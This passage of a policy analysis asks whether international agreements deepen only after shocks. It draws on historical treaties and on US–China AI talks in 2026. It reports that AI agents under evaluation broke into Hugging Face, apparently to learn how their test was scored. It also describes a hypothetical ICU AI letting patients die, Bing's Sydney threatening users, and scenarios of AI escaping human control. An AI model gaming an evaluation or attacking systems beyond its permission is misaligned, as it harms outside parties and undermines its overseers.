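IMO's members adopted tacit acceptance because they were tired of amendments that never took effect, not because of a disaster. It served them well after later disasters. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. IMO adopted new rules on warning lights and cameras for such doors in April 1988, and they took effect in October 1989. Under the older procedure, governments might have adopted the same text just as quickly and then left it waiting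 for acceptances.

### How long it took from shock to text

The table combines these cases with those from earlier sections. Times, rounded to the nearest month, run from the date in the first column to the date governments adopted a text. For a shock without an obvious starting point, the table uses the date of a public announcement, such as WHO's declaration of an emergency over COVID-19 or Iraq's admission in July 1991. An empty cell means no proposal reached a formal decision.

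| Shock | Text adopted | Time taken | Draft before the shock | Standing forum | Decision rule | Harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury poisoning, 4 March 2018 | Power to name chemical attackers, 27 June 2018 | 4 months | Yes, an earlier UN mandate | Yes | Two-thirds vote | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | Yes, guidelines | Yes | Consensus, binds states that join | Yes |
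| *Titanic*, 15 April 1912 | First SOLAS, 20 January 1914 | 1 year 9 months | No | No | Binds states that join | Yes |
| SARS, 12 March 2003 | Revised health regulations, 23 May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | Yes | Yes | Binds members that do not reject | Yes |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | Yes, rival drafts | Yes | Binds states that join | Yes |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Amended health regulations, 1 June 2024 | 4 years 4 months | No | Yes | Binds members that do not reject | Yes |
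| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 20 May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | No | Yes | Binds states that join | Yes |
| Iraq's hidden programme, 7 July 1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 5 years 10 months | No | Yes | Board approval, then each state's consent | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | | Abandoned in the 1960s | Yes | | No |
| Soviet biological programme, 1992 | No treaty | | No | Review conferences only | Consensus | No |
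| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No treaty | | Yes, about 200 pages | Review conferences only | Consensus | No |
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | No new duties | | No | Yes | | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding declaration | | No | Yes | Two-thirds vote, then ratification | No |

Most of the shocks in the table are there because they are well known, so they are not a fair sample. A search for forgotten accidents would add many more cases to the lower half of the table than to the upper half.

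The four texts in the table that had a prior draft took an average of 16 months, compared with 52 months for the four that did not. After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries used the earlier guidelines to draft both conventions within five weeks, according to the IAEA. But easy subjects are more likely to have a prior draft, so some of the difference probably comes from the subject. Preparation also has limits, since having a nearly complete protocol made no difference after the anthrax letters.

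Harm across borders separates successes from failures better than any other column. Six of the seven shocks that harmed or directly threatened other countries led to a binding text, compared with one of the other five. The exception among those five is Iraq, whose weapons programme had hurt nobody abroad, though many governments could imagine being its target.

Having a standing forum, by contrast, explains less about the outcomes than people often suppose. Nearly every case had one, including most of the failures, and the governments that met after the *Titanic* sank reached an agreement without one. A forum may still save time. Britain took 19 months after the sinking to convene a conference in 1913, while the IAEA's Board could call in experts within weeks of Chernobyl.

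The decision rules are hard to compare because they apply to different kinds of texts. They matter most after a text is adopted. The health regulations and the modern SOLAS rules took effect without any action by most parliaments, while the Pandemic Agreement still has no signatures.

### Five proposed conditions

Some writers on warning shots for AI list conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock. The conditions are an institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together, a clear cause of the harm, harm that crosses borders, reasonably well-aligned government interests, and a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

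Chernobyl meets all five conditions, and SARS more or less does too. None of the failures in the table clearly meets them all. The 2009 influenza pandemic comes closest, since it crossed borders, had a known cause and was the responsibility of an established institution, but there was no ready proposal for new duties. The list is a fairly good description of when agreement comes quickly.

These conditions are much less convincing as requirements, because shocks that lacked some of them still led to binding texts. No international institution was in place when the *Titanic* sank. The cause of the ozone hole was still unclear when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Iraq's weapons programme had harmed nobody abroad, and no draft text was ready. COVID-19 lacked both a draft and much political alignment, and its origin is still in dispute. Most of these shocks took longer to produce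 a binding text than Chernobyl did.

The condition of political alignment is also close to circular, because observers tend to learn whether governments' interests were aligned by seeing whether the governments agreed. In May 1986 few people would have called the Soviet Union and the United States aligned on nuclear matters, and they look aligned in retrospect because both accepted the conventions. The condition would be more useful if someone could measure it beforehand, for instance by estimating how much a proposed rule would burden each of the main governments.

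Famous cases are also a weak test of any such list. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table contains only 12 shocks, so many different lists would fit them equally well. Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 were also among the cases used to create the list, so they cannot test it independently.

### What larger samples of treaties show

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by using many agreements, most of them obscure. Koremenos, whose model of renegotiation appeared earlier, later drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' register of treaties. Because the sample is random, it includes forgotten agreements. The results support one part of the theory, that states more often limit an agreement's duration when they are uncertain how the gains will be divided.

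This is better evidence than the history of the NPT alone, but it shows only that states have understandable reasons for putting time limits and renegotiation into their treaties. It does not show that treaties with such provisions later become stricter than treaties without them. A simple comparison of the two groups would not establish that the provisions cause the tightening. States may write a review into a treaty because they already expect to tighten it.

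Haftel and Thompson studied how bilateral investment treaties change after signing, and found that states were more likely to renegotiate a treaty once they had faced claims from investors. But two governments revising investor protections is very different from 190 governments accepting inspections.

The most useful study would start from a long list of accidents and revealed violations, find the agreements that covered each one, and record whether they became stricter in the following years. It would do the same for years without a shock, and for treaties with and without scheduled reviews. Nobody seems to have done this for safety agreements on a large scale. It would be laborious, because someone would have to judge the depth of hundreds of texts, and it would still include few of the most serious cases.

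### Necessary, sufficient, or merely faster

People who say that agreements deepen only after disasters may mean that a shock is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it speeds up changes others have already prepared. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

A shock is not sufficient to produce a deeper agreement, since the table includes at least five clear failures. A shock probably does make an agreement more likely, but the effect is very hard to quantify. The accident count is compatible with almost any figure up to about 58 percent.

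A shock is not always necessary either. The parties to the ozone treaties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs in 2007 and added controls on HFCs in 2016 without one. At a scheduled review in 1986, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange data. IMO's members adopted tacit acceptance because governments were slow to accept amendments. Some agreements even came before any disaster of the kind they guard against, such as the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

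The claim that shocks are necessary is harder to dismiss if it is limited to changes that let an international body look beyond what a government chose to declare. Three changes in the table did this, the Additional Protocol, the 2005 health regulations and the 2018 chemical weapons decision, and all three came after a shock. The changes that governments made in quiet years mostly concerned limits, reporting or procedure. Perhaps governments will let outsiders check up on them only when they have just seen someone else hide something. But three cases are weak evidence for this, and WHO was already using unofficial reports of outbreaks before SARS, with its members' approval.

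The claim that shocks speed up prepared work has the most support, and the health regulations are the best evidence for it. The institution, the subject and most of the governments stayed the same, but the work went much faster after March 2003 than before. Chernobyl also fits because the guidelines were already written. Still, nobody can say how long the work would have taken without the shock, and the revision of the health regulations, which had already run for eight years, may have been closer to completion than it looked.

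Iraq does not fit this third claim, because in 1991 there was no draft to speed up. A shock can evidently start the preparation as well as speed it up, but in Iraq's case the agreement took almost six years.

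## What has moved AI cooperation so far: incidents and meetings, 2023 to 2026

International cooperation on AI safety is only about three years old, but incidents and meetings have both had a chance to deepen it. Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and the incident was widely publicised. About two months later, the United States and China announced a new channel for AI incidents. But they had agreed to hold talks on AI before the break-in, so the timing does not show that the break-in caused the channel.

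### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no rules for governments or companies. A smaller group of countries, not including China, made a voluntary agreement with leading companies that governments should test new models before release.

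The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more commitments, though mainly from companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, explaining which risks they considered intolerable and how they would keep risks below those limits. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits.

This is the closest the summits have come to deepening. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind, so their promise mostly described what they were doing anyway, which is the problem Downs and colleagues saw in many treaties. The other companies had to do more to keep the promise, and some of them missed the deadline without penalty.

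In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and to bring proposals to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts renamed that meeting the AI Action Summit and focused more on jobs, energy and public investment. It produced no thresholds. About 60 countries signed a general statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

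In February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi, this time including both the United States and China. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. Companies made some new voluntary promises, such as testing their models in more languages, but did not tighten the ones they had made in Seoul.

The number of countries backing the main text therefore roughly tripled in a little over two years, but cooperation did not deepen, because governments still had no binding duties. The summits are a poor test of scheduled reviews, though, because they had no agreement to review. Each host chose its own theme, and nobody was responsible for checking whether governments had kept their promises from the previous summit. The main exception was the Seoul deadline for companies, which led several of them to publish something.

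### Expert reports with no power behind them

The Bletchley summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report has come out on schedule and kept up with the technology. It has not added any obligations, because it makes no policy recommendations and no body has to act on its findings. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

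The ozone treaties also rely on regular expert reports, but their parties meet soon after each report and can tighten a limit for everyone. The United Nations has copied part of this arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the findings. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over American objections. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) names Bengio as a co-chair of this panel too.

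The General Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, and neither can impose a duty on a government. For now they resemble a review conference without a treaty, and obligations can grow from one Dialogue to the next only if governments negotiate them elsewhere. It is too early to call either body a failure, and they could still collect the proposals and cost estimates that later negotiators would need.

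In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. That offer may attract members, but it does not obviously include stricter safety rules.

### The Council of Europe's convention

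One international AI agreement does contain binding duties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence.

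The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. At the beginning of 2026, more than a year after the first signatures, it had not met that requirement. The 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents took effect about a month after it was first signed.

The convention's review clause is fairly weak. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and a Conference of the Parties examines how the convention is working. But the convention sets no interval for the conference's meetings, and an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it. A single government could therefore hold up a stricter rule by not replying. The ship safety rules prevent this through tacit acceptance. Unless the parties find another method, such as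 a separate protocol, the convention will probably be hard to deepen even after it enters into force.

### The talks agreed in Beijing

US and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round of talks under President Joe Biden. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

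The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that they planned a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China was interested only because the United States was ahead. An institute at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai viewed the meeting more favourably, as a step towards a more pragmatic dialogue about AI.

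Concern about cyberattacks was already growing. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities to attack computer systems. On 11 July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the release had heightened high-level concern about AI in both the United States and China. By then the two governments had agreed to a new round of talks but had announced few details. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, supported the talks because they would let the United States see where China was succeeding and failing, a reason that had little to do with shared safety.

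### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

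The incident showed governments that a company's own agents had attacked an outside organisation without being told to, which a capability test could not have shown. A foreign government that noticed a similar intrusion might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack by the state where the company is based. Governments therefore have a practical reason to want a quick way to explain such events to each other, whatever they think about wider rules for AI.

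Some of the official response was domestic. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The incident also reached the UN Security Council, where Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke on 23 September alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

They drew different lessons from the incident, which, like reactor accidents, could support more than one policy. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Under his plan, governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Delangue told the council that American models had refused to help defend Hugging Face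 because of their safeguards, so his staff had used an open model from China. He saw control of AI by a few companies and countries as the greater danger.

### The American proposal and the September summit

By early September the two governments were preparing for talks. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) cited people briefed on the plans who said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Washington had also suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month.

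The meeting took place anyway, on Sunday 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, although China has long wanted to reopen that subject.

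China did not immediately accept. Four days later, its commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their existing arrangement for trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought cooperation was possible on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that mistrust and American accusations of AI theft would make it difficult.

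Trump showed no public enthusiasm for new AI rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, just before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Xi said the same day that AI should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes these remarks as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

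Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis came. Late that night the White House published a list of results that included a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both on 26 September.

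The two announcements differed slightly. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the official Chinese text still called it artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text promising it in November. Such small differences are harmless in an announcement, but they would matter more if the two governments also disagreed about what an "incident" was.

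### Did the incident cause the channel?

The announcement came two to three months after the break-in, faster than even the conventions that followed Chernobyl. But several parts of the result were in place before July.

| Part of the result | Before the July incident | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI between the two governments | Agreed in May | First held on 20 September |
| Cyberattacks as a subject | Alarm over Mythos from April | A main American concern in September |
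| Misuse by non-state groups | A protocol planned in May | Largely overtaken by the alert proposal |
| Notice of serious incidents | Not among the plans reported in May | Proposed on 20 September and agreed in outline five days later |
| A date for the next exchange | None announced | November 2026 |

The Hugging Face break-in may have influenced what the governments talked about, but it cannot explain why they decided to talk. In May, Bessent described the danger that outsiders might get hold of a powerful model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November he was saying either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The break-in was an incident of this kind, and it happened between the two statements.

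The case for a direct link between the break-in and the proposal rests mostly on timing and subject matter. An official's statement that the break-in had prompted the proposal would be much better evidence, but the two governments' short announcements of the dialogue and the channel contain no such statement. Bessent's explanation to reporters on 20 September was also general, referring to a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. However, officials do not always give their real reasons, and an American minister negotiating with China had little reason to dwell on an American company's failure.

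The strongest rival explanation is Mythos, which gave both governments a reason to worry about AI and cyberattacks three months before the break-in. The American agenda in early September concerned cyberattacks in general, and an observer could have predicted most of it from the reaction to Mythos without knowing about Hugging Face. A company had released a product and specialists could see what it might do, but no accident or violation had occurred, so Mythos was not a shock in the usual sense. If the release was enough to start the talks, governments can sometimes respond to evidence of a danger before anyone has been hurt.

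The alert system also had precedents. Governments have used hotlines to manage dangerous misunderstandings since the Cold War, and researchers had suggested similar arrangements for AI well before 2026. The Americans therefore had a simple model to copy, whether or not the incident reminded them of it.

The diplomatic calendar also mattered. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami, and Bessent boasted that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each visit gave officials a deadline and a reason to have something to announce. The meetings therefore had part of the effect of scheduled reviews, though no agreement required them. The American side made its proposal four days before the leaders met, much as the IAEA's staff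 had hurried to finish their safeguards proposals before the NPT conference of 1995.

Trade gave the two governments another reason to cooperate. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare-earth exports were both due to expire on 10 November, and China also wanted looser American controls on chips. Agreeing to an alert channel may have been a way to show goodwill without conceding much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit that produced no major breakthroughs but several modest steps, including the AI channel, faster work on military crisis communications and further talks on trade.

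Most plausibly, the series of summits and alarm over Mythos would have produced some kind of AI dialogue in 2026 anyway, and the Hugging Face incident made an alert system an obvious first item for it. On this account, the incident had a real but limited effect, as SARS did in speeding up the revision of the health regulations. The evidence for AI is thinner, though, because the break-in came only about two months after the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk, so there was no long period of slow progress to compare with what followed.

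### How little the two governments promised

When the governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would owe, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Even the loosely worded 1986 notification convention was more specific about what a state must report.

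Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese university's computers, and the company finds out the next day. Nothing in the September announcement requires the company to tell its own government, or the American government to tell China. If American officials used the channel, they would have to choose how much to reveal about the model and the weakness it had exploited, and those details might help a rival. China would face the same choice if the roles were reversed. Without an agreed threshold, either government can always decide that an incident was too small to report.

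The proposal covered incidents that threatened national security, and it is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. An American company's agents had attacked a company headquartered in New York, so the US government might have judged the break-in a matter for the courts.

The result is very shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. American and Chinese officials could already call each other about an AI emergency. An agreed channel might make the call faster and reduce the chance that the other side misreads it, which could be valuable in a crisis. But it does not limit what either country builds or give either the right to inspect anything.

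The American government wanted to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The government was in effect promising at the outset to resist deepening the dialogue. It could change its mind, as governments have done after other shocks, but the date for the next exchange was the only means the September announcement gave anyone to press it to do so.

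### Autumn and the Shenzhen meeting

A week after the announcement that the two sides had agreed to establish a channel, the headline on an interview with Bessent, Brown's (2026) *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described it as something the Americans were going to propose. On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the two countries planned to create it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue would also let them share methods of testing AI models.

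Bessent's plans for the dialogue were more ambitious than the September announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that they covered how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to maintain human oversight. Common testing methods could eventually support real obligations, because governments cannot agree on a limit they have no way to measure. However, on 17 November, two days before the leaders met, it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

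Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were friendly in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two governments were discussing a shared danger that week, but the US was also trying to slow China's AI industry. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad.

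Trump and Xi still disagreed on AI rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling this very important and unaffected by the competition between the two countries.

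If the leaders did agree to this, they extended the Biden–Xi understanding of November 2024 from nuclear weapons to major military action in general. That would deepen cooperation somewhat, and neither the Hugging Face incident nor a scheduled review seems to explain it well. The break-in was not a military event, and human control had been on the two governments' agenda for two years. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and an unwritten promise that only one side has described in detail is hard to rely on and impossible to verify.

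None of these accounts from Shenzhen reports that the incident channel had opened, and there is no public sign that either government has used it. Even a working channel might leave no public sign, since governments might keep an alert secret. The leaders' next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

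## Should AI governance expect to grow only after an incident?

Before the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted any limit on what it may build. People who study AI rules or campaign for them disagree about whether such limits must wait for a disaster. Some think only a crisis can break the deadlock, while others expect governments to misread a crisis or forget it. Still others want texts and procedures ready in case one comes. The most ambitious proposal is for governments to agree on strict limits beforehand.

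### The case for expecting a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think international AI rules are lacking because the main governments have strong reasons to avoid binding rules, not because they are ignorant of the danger. They do not expect better summits to change those reasons. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it sees little to gain from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders how its companies build their models. Many other countries care more about attracting investment and getting access to American or Chinese AI. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

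They examine three earlier crises, starting with the banking collapse of 2007–08, which froze credit in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and emergency powers to step in. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules, known as Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Regulators also began scoring the world's largest banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

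The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to much less. Its program locked users' files, demanded payment, and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, and Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Few international rules followed, because no international body had authority over such attacks or a procedure ready. COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that it produced few or no lasting international arrangements. That conclusion is slightly harsh, since the amended health regulations are now in force for most countries.

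Only one of these three crises quickly produced strong international rules. It struck a field where every major country already had regulators and experts agreed on the cause, while AI mostly lacks such regulators and agreement. The cases therefore show that a crisis can help, but not that one is necessary. No crisis preceded the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, which Wilkinson and colleagues use as a model because an American-led draft was ready years before its adoption was politically possible.

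*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on global AI rules, states more categorically that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". Its examples are the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also cites the Montreal Protocol as a case where swift action was possible.

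All three examples are new institutions, and governments probably find it harder to create an institution than to strengthen one. The argument is therefore more persuasive for AI, which has hardly any international institutions to strengthen, than for ozone after 1987. But the IAEA's founding statute came eleven years after Hiroshima, so even in that case the crisis explains only part of the result. Chesterman also notes that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Mythos were starting to change official attitudes in mid-2026, before any disaster.

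Some people in the industry are just as pessimistic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that several AI chief executives had privately said they wished they could stop. One, he said, thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports the same remark and explains that a company that stopped alone would go out of business. The remark is second-hand and shows only how little one unnamed executive expects of governments. Executives have no special knowledge of how treaties come about, and they have some interest in believing that only governments can stop the race.

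The American and Chinese governments did agree to new talks without a crisis, two months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that their paper was about binding rules.

### Why a shock may be wasted

Even if a crisis is necessary, governments may not learn the right lesson from it. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) attacks the hope that a small disaster will win people over to AI safety without much effort. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

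The essay describes a hypothetical AI system that controls intensive care equipment and lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one patient's relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all. The next such event causes less alarm because people have already heard of a similar one.

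Elmore argues that a warning shot works only on people who already know what kind of event would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. Elmore had spent years thinking about what it would mean for a computer to use language well, and left a job in another field to campaign on AI when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though most people who tried it did not react this way.

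The writer Gwern makes a related point in a comment quoted below Elmore's essay: "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a warning shot by definition does little damage, people can take it as evidence either that the danger is real or that it is manageable. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found this funny because the chatbot could not carry out its threats, and Microsoft adjusted the chatbot.

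These arguments explain well why a shock might fail, but not how often it would. The hospital case is invented, and some real shocks had an obvious lesson. After the *Titanic* sank, anyone could see that it should have carried more lifeboats. Iraq's nuclear programme had killed no one, but governments took it seriously because they already feared nuclear weapons. AI is probably somewhere in between, since many people worry about it but disagree about which danger is worst.

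A more troubling objection is that the first serious incident might also be the last. If an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone, nobody would be left to write the treaty. Some people who made this argument in 2026 also hoped that politicians who understood it might treat AI like the threat of war and act early. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident because it was unlikely to kill them, but an AI catastrophe would. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear weapons after 1945 and said they wanted to abolish them, but distrust kept them from agreeing on terms.

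A rough calculation combines the two problems. Suppose that one serious AI incident in ten would be unsurvivable. Suppose also that one in seven of the others leads to an agreement strong enough to prevent the catastrophe, which is the proportion of severe nuclear accidents that led to a treaty in the earlier count. If the incidents are independent, the chance that the agreement comes first is

(0.9 × 1/7) ÷ (0.9 × 1/7 + 0.1) ≈ 56 percent.

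The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the one-in-seven figure depends on a single success, but the calculation can still illustrate how much preparation might help. If better preparation meant that one survivable incident in three led to a strong agreement, the chance would rise to 75 percent.

### Preparing something to adopt

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly after one. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and technical language. They would write the text in separate parts, so that governments could choose the ones that fit the event. Existing bodies would enforce it. Governments would also agree on "red lines", or risks they consider unacceptable, and on what should happen when someone crosses one. A government may find it easier to approve a draft that does not yet bind it.

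In the earlier cases, having a draft ready saved time only when the main governments wanted the agreement. A draft AI agreement also needs constant updating, because any specific technical limits in it may be out of date by the time a crisis makes adoption politically possible.

Governments would also have to agree on which incidents count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases called for international coordination, two called for an alert, and three needed no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI.

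The exercise also exposed a weakness in existing law. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights only if death, injury or property damage results. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run it. A company can see that someone has copied the weights but usually cannot see what the thief does next. The international health regulations avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case, regardless of the harm it causes.

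Other harms are continuous. Chatbots may damage the mental health of some users in many countries every week, so a simple threshold would either always be triggered or never be. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their usual losses from fraud and respond when they exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common or severe the harm was. This seems sensible, but companies would first have to all measure the harm in the same way. Ten chosen cases also cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm in daily use.

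Regular contact is the easiest way to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend private lines between governments and working relationships between technical experts, whose informal exchanges helped contain WannaCry. They model the private lines on the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up only after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. So even this modest measure followed a shock.

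Preparation also has drawbacks. Governments that expect to adopt strict rules after a crisis may feel less pressure to adopt any beforehand. Countries that take no part in the drafting may have to follow rules that others wrote, as many poorer countries did after the banking crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

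### Agreeing before a disaster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The agreement would stop countries from building AI far more capable than humans until they know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later.

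The draft bans any AI training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI easier to train. Some companies had already exceeded the main limit, so developers would have to stop work they were doing. By Downs and colleagues' measure, this would be an extremely deep agreement.

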